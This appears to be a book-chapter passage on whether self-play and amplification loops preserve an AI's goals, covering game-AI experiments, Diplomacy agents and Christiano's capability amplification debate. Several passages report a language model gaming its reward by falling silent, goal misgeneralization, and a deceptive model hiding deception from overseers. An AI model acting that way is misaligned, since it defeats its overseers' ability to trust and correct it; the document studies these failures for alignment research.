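The adversarial tests of KataGo changed its opponent but not its network or the scoring rule. Other researchers have changed the scoring rule or a trained program's environment. Retraining under a new rule tests how expert iteration responds to a different objective. Changing the game without retraining bears more directly on goal preservation, because it tests how much of the objective the network has learned.

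### Chess with one rule changed

In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020), Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, trained AlphaZero on nine variants of chess in search of livelier forms of the game. Each variant makes one main change to the rules. Eight change which moves are legal, for instance by banning castling or letting pawns step backwards. The ninth changes the result of stalemate, in which the player to move is not in check but has no legal move. Stalemate is a draw in ordinary chess, but in this variant the player who forces it wins.

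The researchers trained a new network from scratch for each variant, with the same settings and 800 simulations per move. Each network learned to play for what its variant's rules rewarded. In the variant where pawns move only one square at a time, Black puts a knight on a square where a pawn could normally attack two knights at once, because the pawn now needs two moves to make that attack.

Counting stalemate as a win slightly increased White's advantage. At one second per move, White scored 53.0%, compared with 51.8% in ordinary chess. At one minute per move, White scored 51.1%, compared with 50.8%. With 1,000 games of each, that difference could be due to chance. Tomašev and colleagues had no established programs to test these networks against, so they relied on Kramnik's opinion of the play and assumed that small rule changes would leave the networks about as strong.

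The same loop worked for every variant without being redesigned. But each network trained under only one set of rules, so none had an earlier goal to keep or lose.

### What the score leaves out

A loop that follows its score this closely also fails to train for whatever the score omits. AlphaGo Zero's objective did not include the winning margin, which is fine in a match but makes the program less useful for studying a game. Once one side is certain to win, most moves have nearly the same winning chance, even if one gives away 20 points. Handicap games have a similar problem, because the stronger player starts so far behind that every move may appear to lose.

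To make KataGo more useful in both situations, Wu added the margin to what its search maximizes. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* gives the total as

u(x) = sign(x) + c · (2/π) · arctan((x − x₀)/b)

Here x is the final margin in points, and sign(x) is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. x₀ is the margin the network predicts at the start of the search, b is the width of the board, and c sets the weight of the second term. The curve is steepest around x₀ and then flattens. On a 19 × 19 board, finishing 19 points better than predicted adds 0.5c, and another 38 points add only about 0.3c. If c is 0.5, the first 19 points add 0.25, as much as raising the chance of winning by 12.5 percentage points. A program with this objective should sometimes accept a slightly higher risk of losing for more points, whereas AlphaGo Zero's objective did not reward extra points.

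KataGo's ownership predictions speed up training because they show where a mistake was. If the program loses after misjudging one corner, the ownership prediction will be wrong in that corner, whereas the result shows only that the program lost. The objective changed only because Wu included the margin in the quantity that the search maximizes, since predicting ownership does not change the objective by itself.

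Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero's design, has an objective that ignores how long a win takes. Checkmate in five moves and checkmate in fifty both score +1, so when either is certain, the score doesn't favor the shorter route. In *Leela (lack of) endgame technique?*, a thread on the TalkChess forum, a user wrote that version 0.24.1 outplayed the program Stockfish in the middlegame but then gave away pieces for nothing in won endgames. The user said it played well again only when threatened by the fifty-move rule, which lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. This is one person's account, but it fits the objective, since delay puts the win at risk only as a draw approaches.

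Haque (2021) lists two outputs that Leela's developers added to AlphaZero's design. One predicts how many moves remain in the game, so a search can choose the quickest of several wins. The other gives separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss, so a search could treat a certain draw differently from an equal chance of winning or losing.

### A maze with moved gaps

Tamassia and Böhmer (2025), in *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes*, kept the objective fixed and changed the environment after training. Their agent starts in the top-left corner of an 8 × 8 grid and has to reach the bottom-right corner. Two horizontal walls cross the grid, each with a gap near one end. The researchers trained AlphaZero with the gaps at opposite ends, then moved the gaps and tested the agent without retraining. An agent that reaches the goal after t steps earns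 0.95ᵗ, so a direct route of 14 steps earns about 0.49. After 100 steps the agent earns nothing.

During the tests, the search used an accurate model of the new maze, but the network had learned from the old one. The network's only input was the agent's coordinates, so it could not detect that the walls had changed. When the researchers swapped the two gaps, standard AlphaZero did badly even with a relatively large search.

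The search gets stuck because it values walking into the wall more highly than turning back. Suppose the agent is standing where the gap used to be, the network rates that square at v, and each step discounts value by 5%. Walking into the wall carries no other penalty and leaves the agent in place, so the search values that move at 0.95v. A step back leads to a square that the network rates at about 0.95v, because it was one step further from the goal in the old maze. After the discount, the search values that move at about 0.90v. A line of play that walks into the wall 13 times in a row still keeps half its value.

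Tamassia and Böhmer's modified search, Extra-Deep Planning, makes three changes. It drops the exploration bonus, so the search goes deep along the line that looks best. It keeps the useful part of the search tree from one move to the next. It also forbids a line of play from returning to a square it has already visited. With all three changes, the agent solved every maze, even with small searches. Without the ban on repeated squares, its score on the swapped mazes fell almost to zero at every search size they tried, and even a tree of 512 nodes did not get past the wall.

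The agent probably kept heading for the closed gap because its network's estimates were out of date and the standard search did not get far enough to override them, rather than because the gap had become its goal. The modified search reached the real goal using a network trained in the same way, and the objective was in the search's model of the maze throughout. However, Tamassia and Böhmer never moved the goal square, so their experiment does not test whether the agent would have followed it.

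### Actions that MuZero has not tried

Extra-Deep Planning could rely on an accurate model of the new maze. MuZero's search has to use a model learned from its own games. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, tested how well that model evaluates different policies in three tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft and playing the Atari game *Breakout*. For a sequence of h actions, they compared the true discounted reward with the model's prediction:

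error = | Σ γᵏ r_k − Σ γᵏ u_k |

where r is the real reward, u is the predicted reward, and k runs from 0 to h − 1. To evaluate a policy, they averaged the differences over the sequences it would produce.

MuZero's model was generally not accurate enough to evaluate policies, and it got worse as a policy moved further from the one that had collected the training data. This limits how far planning can improve a policy, because finding a better one requires evaluating actions that the program rarely takes. Even so, MuZero agents played substantially better with search than without it throughout training. According to He and colleagues, this is because the network's policy directs the search towards familiar actions, where the model is more accurate. They note that the value network may also contribute.

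In the mazes, the same reliance on the policy could hurt performance, because the policy still favored the old route. AlphaZero did better in some mazes when Tamassia and Böhmer removed the policy from the search. A MuZero agent would probably have a second problem, because its model would still contain the old gaps.

A change of objective should also be harder for MuZero than for AlphaZero. MuZero's model predicts rewards as well as future states, so its search would keep using the old rewards until training on new games corrected the predictions. AlphaZero's search would apply the new rule as soon as it reached the end of a game. He and colleagues did not change the environment or the objective, so these are predictions from MuZero's design.

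### A moved coin, with and without search

When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in CoinRun, the agents they had trained generally ran past it to the end of the level. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to test how well agents cope with levels they have not seen. Its designers varied the obstacles and difficulty from level to level but always put the coin at the far right, so they could not tell from an agent's success on new levels whether it was aiming for the coin.

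The share of levels in which an agent collects the coin does not show whether it was seeking the coin either. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent trained on 100,000 levels collected the coin in 59.13% of levels when it was placed randomly. A baseline agent collected it in 55.50%, and the difference may only reflect better skill at avoiding monsters and lava. The standard agent did not seek out the coin and kept moving to the right, past it. Langosco and colleagues' way of classifying failures is more informative. They counted dying or getting stuck as a failure of capability, and reaching the end of the level without the coin as goal misgeneralization.

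The CoinRun agent did not use expert iteration or any search, so the result does not show that an AlphaZero-style agent would also run past the coin. With an accurate simulator, a search that reached the coin would find the reward there and could steer the agent towards it, whatever the network's estimates favored. If the search covered only the next 15 steps and the coin was 40 steps away, the agent's direction would depend on the network's estimates, which might still favor the right-hand wall.

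Training the network to imitate a search would not remove that risk, because the training examples would still not separate the coin from the wall. When the coin is near, search could hide the network's mistake without correcting it.

### Hex with the winning condition reversed

The most direct test for a game-playing program would be to change the winning condition, keep the trained network, and see whether its value estimate follows the new rule. Soemers, Mella and colleagues (2021) ran a similar test in *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants*, although their aim was to save computation by reusing networks. They trained AlphaZero-style networks on many board games, including Hex and Misère Hex, in which a player who connects their own two edges loses. They then had networks trained on one of these two games play the other, using 800 simulations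 per move under the new rules. Each played against a network that was trained on the new game and used the same amount of search.

The transferred networks lost every game, whichever way they were transferred, over 300 games per pairing. Changing the board size did much less damage. The network trained on 11 × 11 Hex won all its games on a 13 × 13 board against the network trained on that size, although the 13 × 13 network had been through fewer rounds of training because games on larger boards take longer.

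The network's value estimate v could not reflect the new rule, because the network's input describes the stones, the player to move and the latest moves, but not the winning condition. Each position therefore gets the same v in both games. Only the search could take the change into account, by reaching finished games, and 800 simulations on a 121-cell board were not enough for it to win a single game.

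Reversing the sign of v would not solve this, because v predicts who will connect when both players are trying to, and in Misère Hex both are trying not to. If White can complete a chain whenever she likes, she is winning at Hex, but she is not necessarily losing at Misère Hex, because she can leave the chain unfinished for as long as she has other moves.

A score of zero also does not distinguish a wrong goal from weak play, since a beginner would lose every game to a trained opponent. A random opponent would provide a clearer test. Against one, the raw network should win about half its games of Misère Hex if it played at random, but if it was still trying to connect, it would usually succeed and so lose nearly all of them. Soemers and colleagues measured win rates only against trained opponents. Nobody appears to have published the full test, with value estimates recorded under both rules.

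The researchers did, however, retrain the transferred networks on the new game for 20 hours. The table shows how often each network then won at 11 × 11 Misère Hex against a network trained only on that game for 20 hours. For the last column, they reset the final layers before retraining so that the program would start with a less biased policy.

| Network first trained on | Without retraining | After retraining | After retraining with final layers reset |
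|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 Hex | 0% | 57% | 87% |
| 9 × 9 Hex | 0% | 94% | 96% |
| 11 × 11 Hex | 0% | 98% | 93% |
| 13 × 13 Hex | 0% | 57% | 73% |
| 19 × 19 Hex | 0% | 3% | 1% |

The 11 × 11 network trained for 20 hours to connect, then for 20 more to avoid connecting. It ended up far better at avoiding connection than a network trained only to do that. It had twice as much training in total, so the comparison isn't even. Still, knowing how stones connect helps with both goals, and the loop redirected that knowledge to the opposite goal. If an AI system's goals depended on a similar loop, this would be a reason to worry about how later rounds are scored as much as about the goal it started with.

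The 19 × 19 network is an exception that is hard to explain. It had fewer rounds of training, but that can't be the whole reason, because it won 45% of its games after retraining on ordinary 11 × 11 Hex. Some of what it had learned earlier may have been particularly harmful in Misère Hex. Since Soemers and colleagues trained only one network for each variant, the result could also be peculiar to that network.

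After smaller changes of objective, a network sometimes still had some success. In the game Broken Line, players try to make a diagonal line of a given length. A network trained to make lines of four won 19% of its games when three were enough, presumably because every line of four contains a line of three. A network trained to make lines of three won 6% when four were needed. Networks trained on lines of five and six scored close to 50% in each other's games, but so did almost every retrained Broken Line network, which suggests that most of those games were drawn. *Towards a General Transfer Approach for Policy-Value Networks* (Soemers, Mella and colleagues, 2024) summarizes a later version of the study with 150 pairs of game variants. Many transfers succeeded, but some networks did worse after retraining than networks trained only on the new game.

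A fairer test of the value estimate would include the winning condition in the network's input. KataGo comes closer to that, because it was trained under varied rules that are part of its input. Wu also varied komi, which can decide the winner. A player who leads by seven points on the board wins with a komi of 6.5 and loses with 7.5. KataGo's network was regularly trained on such changes, so its estimate could learn to reflect them. It was not trained this way on the superko rule, and in the gift attack its predictions did not respond to a change in that rule.

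## Diplomacy: improving play while keeping it close to human play

In Go, chess and Hex, two players have opposite interests, so the scoring rule determines, at least in principle, which moves are good. The board game Diplomacy has seven players who need one another's help, so the value of a move also depends on what the others expect. Researchers at Facebook's AI laboratory, later Meta AI, found that self-play could produce agents that did well among their own copies but badly among human-like players. They then added a requirement to the training loop that agents stay close to human play. Their agents offer a rare test of whether a requirement besides the score can hold through many rounds of training.

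### Why the score is not enough

Diplomacy players command armies and fleets on a map of Europe with 75 provinces. Thirty-four of these contain supply centers, and a player who controls 18 centers wins. All players write their orders at the same time and then reveal them. A unit can hold its province, move to a neighboring one, carry an army across water, or support another unit, including another player's. In the no-press version, players cannot exchange messages, so they must signal their intentions through their orders.

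If nobody wins outright, a common scoring system gives player i, who holds C_i centers, a score of

C_i² / Σ_j C_j²

Four survivors with 12, 10, 8 and 4 centers would score 44%, 31%, 20% and 5%. The average over all seven players is always 1/7, or 14.3%.

Suppose a French army and a German army both stand next to Belgium, where England has one unit. Neither army can take Belgium alone, but either can if the other supports it. If both attack or both offer support, neither takes Belgium. "France attacks, Germany supports" and the reverse are both Nash equilibria, because neither player gains by changing only their own order. A player who has learned one equilibrium will keep failing to coordinate with players who have learned the other.

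In Go, no opponent can exploit a player who follows an equilibrium. That guarantee disappears in Diplomacy, however long self-play continues.

### An agent that learned only from itself

*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) trained an agent called DORA without any human games. Its training loop resembles AlphaZero's, but ordinary tree search does not work when players move simultaneously. Instead, a policy network proposes about 50 sets of orders for each player, and the program looks one turn ahead, using a value network to rate the results. It then repeatedly shifts each player towards orders that would have done better against the others' choices. The average over 256 repetitions approximates an equilibrium, and the policy network learns to reproduce it.

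The researchers first tested this method on a two-player version, France against Austria. Five leading players, one of them ranked first on the website webDiplomacy, played 26 games against DORA. DORA averaged 87%, or 78% after a correction for luck in its own random choices. Like KataGo, it was still easy to exploit, and an opponent trained specifically against it won 90.5% of games.

In the full game, DORA was compared with SearchBot, which learned from human games and searched before choosing its orders. According to *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020), SearchBot had an average score of 26.6% against people on webDiplomacy. The table shows one agent's score against six copies of another.

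| One agent | Six copies of | Score of the one agent |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA, second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second training run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Agent started from human games | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Agent started from human games | DORA | 3.2% |

SearchBot did far worse among DORAs than the 11.0% DORA scored, so DORA's low score doesn't seem to come from weakness alone. Even two runs of the same program, differing only in their random starting weights, each did badly among copies of the other. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that the runs probably reached different, incompatible equilibria.

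The agent that started from human games did much better among SearchBots, but its advantage shrank as training continued. Its score fell from 36.3% after 50,000 training updates to 28.4% after 300,000. This happened even though the proposed orders during training always came from the original human-trained network, as a precaution. Without this precaution, the score fell to 20.5% after only 100,000 updates. Human play had shaped the starting network, but nothing in the later rounds encouraged the program to stay close to human play.

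### A price for leaving human play

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, changed what the search maximizes. They trained a network to predict human moves and used it as a fixed reference, which they call the anchor policy, τ. The search looks for a policy π that maximizes

u(π) − λ · D_KL(π‖τ)

Here u is the expected score given what the other players do, and λ sets the price of departing from τ. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

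D_KL(π‖τ) = Σ_a π(a) · log[π(a)/τ(a)]

It is zero when the two policies are identical, large when π often chooses actions that τ almost never chooses, and infinite if π ever chooses an action to which τ gives zero probability.

Suppose people in some position choose a usual order 90% of the time and an unusual one 10% of the time. The usual order has an expected score of 0.20 and the unusual one 0.30. If the other players' behavior is fixed, the best policy is

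π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp[u(a)/λ]

With λ = 0.1, the extra 0.10 multiplies the odds of the unusual order by e, or about 2.7, which raises its probability from 10% to 23%. With λ = 0.01, the same 0.10 multiplies the odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and the search chooses the unusual order almost every time. The next table gives the quantity being maximized for three policies.

| Probability of the unusual order | Expected score | KL divergence | Total, λ = 0.1 | Total, λ = 0.01 |
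|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, as people play | 0.210 | 0 | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| 23% | 0.223 | 0.073 | 0.216 | 0.222 |
| 100% | 0.300 | 2.303 | 0.070 | 0.277 |

In a real game the other players are choosing too, so the program makes this calculation for everyone, updates the expected scores, and repeats.

With λ = 0.1, the search predicted human orders about as accurately as the anchor did, and against six copies of the anchor it scored 1.4 times as much as the anchor did. DORA matched only 29.1% of human orders. Jacob and colleagues also tried ordinary MCTS, guided by networks trained on human games, in chess and Go. With most settings, search made the program both stronger and slightly better at predicting human moves. People also plan ahead, so a program that plans should resemble them more, up to a point.

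### The loop with a frozen reference

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes Diplodocus, an agent trained in a loop that includes this kind of search. Its anchor learned only from the orders of players in the top half of the ratings, in roughly 46,000 online games. The loop starts with copies of the human-trained policy and value networks. Each round works much as it did for DORA, except that the search subtracts the penalty. Training then distills the search's policies and values into the two networks, while the anchor stays fixed.

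The penalty limits the total change in the policy only if the reference policy stays frozen. In the example above, a penalty with λ = 0.1 and a frozen reference holds the unusual order at 23% in every round, as long as the expected scores stay the same. If each new policy became the reference for the next, the odds of the unusual order would grow by another factor of 2.7 each round, and its probability would reach 45% in the second round and 94% in the fifth. After ten rounds the policy would be where a single round with λ = 0.01 would have put it, though each step would look small.

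Jacob and colleagues point out that MCTS approximately maximizes value while staying close to the policy that guides it, though with the two policies swapped in the divergence. In AlphaZero that policy comes from the latest network, so the reference moves as the network trains, and the program can drift far from where it began even though each search stays close to the current policy. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), a self-driving project, also penalizes distance from a fixed copy of human behavior. It uses the swapped form, D_KL(τ‖π), which penalizes a policy mainly for neglecting things that people do.

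Diplodocus's search allows for players with values of λ from 0.1, which keeps them fairly close to human habits, down to 0.0001. After the first turn, though, Diplodocus chooses its own orders with λ = 0.0001. At that value, an expected gain of only 0.001 multiplies the odds of an order by 22,000, so the penalty for departing from human play has little direct effect on the orders Diplodocus finally plays. Human play influences them mostly through the orders the network proposes and the search's predictions of what other players will do.

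To see whether training had kept the network close to human play, Bakhtin and colleagues measured how often its top-ranked order matched the human player's in about 630 games held out from the anchor's training. For the version called Diplodocus-High, the match rate stayed high while its score against human-like agents rose considerably. Agents trained without the penalty drifted away from human play, even one that had started from it. This is good evidence that the penalty worked, but the test covered only the raw network in positions that people had reached. When Diplodocus plays, it uses a search with a much smaller λ.

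### Two hundred games with people

Bakhtin and colleagues then ran a tournament with 62 human participants, from beginners to experts. Every game had six people and one agent. The participants knew that one player was an agent but not which one. The researchers paid them by the hour instead of by result, to discourage collusion.

Besides DORA, the tournament included two versions of Diplodocus and an agent called BRBot. Diplodocus-High trained with λ values of 0.01 and 0.1, and Diplodocus-Low with 0.0001 and 0.1. BRBot learned to maximize its score against copies of the human imitation policy, with no penalty on its own moves. The table gives Elo ranks among the 43 participants, human and artificial, who played at least five games. The margins are one standard error.

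| Player | Rank | Average score | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 27% ± 4% | 50 |
| Highest-rated human | 2 | 25% ± 6% | 13 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 26% ± 4% | 50 |
| BRBot | 6 | 23% ± 4% | 50 |
| DORA | 32 | 13% ± 3% | 50 |

Diplodocus clearly did better than DORA. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that the results do not prove Diplodocus better than the best people, or even clearly better than BRBot. A clearer comparison with BRBot would help show whether an agent's own play has to stay near human play, or whether practicing with human-like partners is enough. In a larger test against other programs, both versions of Diplodocus scored 28–29% and BRBot scored 18%. But five of the eight baseline agents used the same kind of penalized search as Diplodocus, which may have favored Diplodocus.

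Three expert players also reviewed games without knowing which agent had played them. Each picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent, the most human-like, and the one they would most like to cooperate with. Their opinions otherwise differed widely, with one calling Diplodocus-Low "exceptional" and another calling it "very weak". Some of Diplodocus's play was unconventional. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes it playing Germany, traditionally a land power, mainly with fleets, and in another game moving into an Austrian home center so early that many players would have taken it as an act of war.

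### Keeping behavior and keeping a goal

These experiments come closer to goal preservation than anything in Go or chess, because the designers wanted a learned property of the first network to last while later networks grew stronger. The property largely lasted, but it was a pattern of behavior, and an explicit penalty for departing from a stored copy of the first network maintained it. The network did not have to preserve human habits from round to round by itself, just as AlphaGo Zero's network did not have to preserve the rules of Go.

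The anchor also captures what people do but not why they do it. Suppose Germany leaves an ally's undefended center alone. The player may value loyalty, or may fear revenge and plan to take the center once the ally can't retaliate. The training example is the same either way. If an agent learns to leave the center alone, we can't tell from that what it will do then. One of the experts judged Diplodocus-High the most human-like of the agents but least wanted to work with it, because it seemed "very much in it for itself".

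In one sense, the objective changed while the behavior stayed similar. The first policy network learned to predict human orders, while later ones learned from a search that maximized score minus a penalty for departing from human play. In AlphaGo Zero, by contrast, the scoring rule stayed the same while play went from random moves to superhuman Go. So a system can keep its goal while its behavior changes, and similar behavior doesn't prove that the goal has stayed the same.

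A test of goals would use situations where different goals lead to different orders. Diplomacy has another common scoring system, in which all survivors of a draw score equally. The player with 4 centers in the earlier example would then score 25%, the same as the player with 12, and would have much less reason to risk an attack. Diplodocus's network takes the scoring system as an input, so researchers could check whether its play changes to suit the system. The published experiments instead measure how strong its play is and how closely it resembles human play.

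The penalty is also least reliable in unfamiliar situations, according to *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024). Suppose a person would never take some action, but an imitation trained on limited data gives it a probability of 1%. An agent that takes the action 1% of the time has zero divergence from the imitation but infinite divergence from the person. The paper proves that, for an idealized imitator, once something unprecedented happens, some policy with a nearly maximal score diverges only slightly from the imitation. This is because a careful imitator cannot rule out simple behavior in a situation where it has never seen the person act.

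Cohen and colleagues found a milder version of this in a language model. The model played a teacher and earned reward when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. They limited its total KL divergence from the original model to 20 over a whole conversation. The teacher learned to say nothing, because the student's empty replies counted as neutral and reliably earned half the maximum reward. Switching to silence used up much of the KL limit at the start. After that, the original model also predicted more silence, so staying silent added almost no divergence.

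Diplodocus may be less exposed to this problem, since Diplomacy's board and rules are fixed and Diplodocus's anchor learned from tens of thousands of games. As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that gives each action only the lowest probability that any plausible model of the person would give it, and asks for help when those models disagree. With high probability, an agent that stays close to this imitator also stays close to the person. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version, and the guarantee would cover only the agent's actions.

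## Christiano's argument from AlphaGo Zero to alignment

Diplodocus needed a stored copy of its first policy to stay close to human play. In October 2017, within days of DeepMind's announcement of AlphaGo Zero, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, had expressed the more ambitious hope that the amplification step itself could keep a system's goals intact while making the system smarter.

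Christiano had proposed loops of this kind before. Yudkowsky noticed the resemblance too, and in MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* he described the program's training as "Paul-Christiano-style capability amplification".

### The argument in four steps

*AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* starts from a problem with ordinary reinforcement learning, which needs a reward function. Nobody knows where to get one that faithfully tracks what people care about. Christiano's way around this is to think of AlphaGo Zero as a program that repeatedly improves a policy, instead of one that maximizes a reward. Spelled out, the argument runs:

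1. AlphaGo Zero improves its policy with an operator, MCTS, and trains its network to match the result. By repeating this, it moves towards a fixed point of the operator, which is a policy that the operator leaves unchanged.
2. The loop does not have to use MCTS. Another policy improvement operator could take its place.
3. There may be an operator that preserves alignment, so that if an aligned policy goes in, a more capable aligned policy comes out.
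4. If so, the same loop could start from a weak aligned policy and produce systems that are both very powerful and aligned.

In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, Christiano defined an aligned AI as one that is trying to do what you want. The starting policy in step 4 can therefore be weak, as long as it is trying to do what you want.

One operator he has in mind is a question-answering system that consults itself. If asked whether a town should close its bridge for repairs this summer, the system might ask itself how worn the bridge is, how many people cross it and what a delay would cost, then combine the answers. Training would teach it to give the combined answer directly, and it could then use that skill on the parts of a bigger question. The other operator is letting a policy "think longer". Christiano hopes that a policy that already "wants", in some sense, to be aligned would become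 both smarter and more aligned by thinking longer.

Christiano does not propose using AlphaGo Zero's own search in this way. He says that MCTS would not preserve alignment if someone used it to pursue a simple goal in the real world. When a reader called Gurkenglas asked how he knew, another reader, Ofer, answered that MCTS maximizes a function that somebody has written. If the function is imperfect, strong enough optimization will depart from what its author wanted. Suppose a delivery firm scores plans by the number of parcels marked as delivered. A short search finds better routes, but a much longer one may find a plan in which drivers mark every parcel as delivered before leaving the depot.

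AlphaGo Zero is good evidence for step 1, with a qualification about the objective that I come to below.

Later systems support step 2, since DORA's loop used an equilibrium search instead of MCTS, and Boige and colleagues' loop only compared the available moves. Step 3 is a conjecture, as Christiano acknowledges, though he thought finding such an operator was a tractable research problem.

A fixed point can still be a bad policy. If a network assigns zero probability to a winning move, the move's exploration bonus is also zero, and the search may never try it. The network then learns to assign it zero again. Silver and colleagues added random noise at the root of the search partly to avoid this kind of problem.

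### A mistake about rollouts

Christiano describes AlphaGo Zero's amplification as MCTS plus "a rollout to see who wins". A rollout is a fast game played from the current position to the end, like the random playouts in the first Hex experiments. Earlier versions of AlphaGo used rollouts, but AlphaGo Zero did not. The DeepMind announcement that Christiano links to lists this difference.

Step 1 still holds after the correction, because the search still improves the policy. But the mistake obscures where the program gets its information about winning. If every simulation ended in a finished game, the objective would be part of the operator. In AlphaGo Zero, the objective reaches the search mainly through the value estimate v.

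If v were not trained on the winners of finished games, the loop could settle on a fixed point as useless as the symmetry-seeking program. So AlphaGo Zero moves towards a fixed point of the search combined with the correction of v by actual game results.

Christiano wants a loop that works without a reward function, but AlphaGo Zero had one, which weakens the analogy where he needs it most. Describing the program by its operator omits the reward, but the program still depends on it.

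### Unsafe distillation and its price

In January 2019 the forum LessWrong republished *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, and readers discussed it in the comments. Ofer objected that step 3 covers only half of each round. Write the loop as

A_(k+1) = Distill(Amplify(A_k))

where A_k is the policy after k rounds. Even if Amplify preserves alignment perfectly, the next policy comes from ordinary supervised learning, which Ofer considered unsafe in general. Ofer thought that making distillation safe was probably the hardest part of the whole approach.

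Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, analyses a version in which a human answers questions with help from a model M, and M learns to imitate the combination, Amp(M). The fixed point is an enormous tree of humans consulting one another, which Christiano calls HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". Hubinger notes that training reaches it only in the limit of a perfect predictor over all possible inputs, with infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time. So even if HCH would be aligned, a real model trained for a limited number of rounds may not be.

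His remedy is to have Amp(M) inspect M for deceptive or catastrophic behavior each time the target of imitation changes. This adds a check to every round, though it is much less certain than counting stones on a Go board. Hubinger warns that a deceptive model might hide its deception even from a stronger overseer.

Wei Dai, another participant in the 2019 discussion, replied to Ofer by pointing to three techniques that Christiano had suggested for making distillation safe. Adversarial training means searching for inputs that make a model fail and training the model on them. Verification means trying to prove that the model behaves acceptably over a range of inputs, and transparency means understanding its internal workings. Ofer agreed that these techniques could help but doubted that the resulting system could compete with systems built without such restrictions.

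Ofer put numbers on this doubt, using X for the number of years OpenAI would need to build an artificial general intelligence (AGI) as quickly as it could on $10 million a year. He gave a 10% chance that an aligned version built by amplification would take at most 5X years, 30% for at most 10X and 60% for at most 100X, which leaves a 40% chance that it would take longer still. These are one person's guesses, and Ofer assumed that distillation uses only supervised learning plus whatever makes it safe.

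Wei Dai held a similar view, reasoning that someone who optimizes only for efficiency will probably get more of it than someone who must also optimize for safety. Wei Dai was unsure how much to defer to more optimistic researchers such as Christiano, who had thought about the details, and worried that early work might not settle the matter. If a safety method makes little progress, the problem may be too hard, but the method may also be wrong or the attempt premature. Optimists could therefore remain optimistic until it was too late to prepare anything else.

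Christiano commented that he normally put the chance of being "fine without any kind of coordination" at about 50%. Wei Dai asked which risks and what period this estimate covered, but got no answer in the thread.

AlphaGo Zero has little bearing on this dispute, because its designers didn't have to give up any strength to keep it aimed at winning. Nine rounds of adversarial training weakened KataGo's network without securing it. That result is discouraging for one of the three techniques, although it concerns mistakes in play and not a change of goals.

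### Someone always wins at Go

Charlie Steiner raised a different difficulty. In Go, the search can estimate how well it is doing by looking at future positions, and eventually somebody wins, which keeps the policy from drifting away from reality. A system that learns by predicting a human who consults the same system has no such outcome to prevent drift.

Steiner had at first misunderstood the "tree" in amplification, and withdrew part of the comment after realizing that it meant breaking a question into smaller ones. Christiano still accepted the main point, agreeing that AlphaGo Zero is in a real sense "better-grounded" than iterated amplification in general and more likely to be stable. He added that this was partly why his team experimented with amplification.

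Gurkenglas suggested that amplification might be grounded too, because at the bottom of the tree a human must answer without the model's help. Steiner accepted this for collecting training data but not for the amplification itself. A simulated game of Go has a winner even if both players move at random, but a chain of questions and answers doesn't produce a comparable verdict if every answer is bad.

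The correction about rollouts requires a small change to Steiner's argument. In AlphaGo Zero, the verdict comes mainly from complete self-play games rather than simulated ones. MuZero's success at board games suggests that this is enough.

AlexMennen's account of AlphaGo Zero leads to a more hopeful conclusion. In this account, search raises both capability and alignment, and distillation lowers both a little. On this view, designers of an amplification loop can accept imperfect distillation as long as it causes only the kinds of alignment problem that the next amplification step will correct. In Christiano's proposal, the human overseer would correct them.

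This is a useful way to state the requirement, but the requirement is hard to meet. Even in Go it is not always met. In the ring attack on KataGo, very long searches often repeated the network's mistake. A human overseer who trusts the model's answers could similarly miss an error in them.

### Aligned parts and imperfect copies

In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky (2018) questions step 3. One of his several objections uses an imagined Go network that improves itself with no outside measure of winning. He concludes from it that amplification can work only if the thing being amplified would become very smart given unlimited time. He thinks a civilization of long-lived Paul Christianos might do well, but he is much less confident in a large number of agents with an IQ of 90 who each exist for a day.

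Yudkowsky also objects to how the agents combine. Suppose each agent begins the day knowing arithmetic and can learn algebra by the evening. He asks how a long succession of them could invent Hessian-free optimization, a technique for training neural networks that has no simple everyday metaphor. They might do it by following instructions, as people could carry out a computer program by hand without understanding it. But then their good intentions would have no influence on what the program did, because each agent would be like a clerk copying symbols who can't tell whether the whole office is designing a vaccine or a weapon.

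Christiano replied that he thinks misalignment results from particular optimization pressures, and that his case does not depend on aligned parts making an aligned whole. His plan is to start with weak agents that contain no harmful optimization, combine them without introducing any, and repeat. He agreed that aligned agents could still carry out unaligned optimization together. He thought the remaining disagreement was about whether difficult thinking can be broken into small pieces. He wanted to settle that by experiment and hoped for good demonstrations within a year or two. Two years later, he wrote in the comments that progress had been reasonable but much slower than he had hoped.

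Yudkowsky was most interested in the role of imitation. If a developer rewards a program for solving a Rubik's Cube, the program may solve it but also do something the reward doesn't measure, such as using the computer's memory to send out phone signals. An exact imitation of a trustworthy person would avoid this problem, because it would have only that person's properties.

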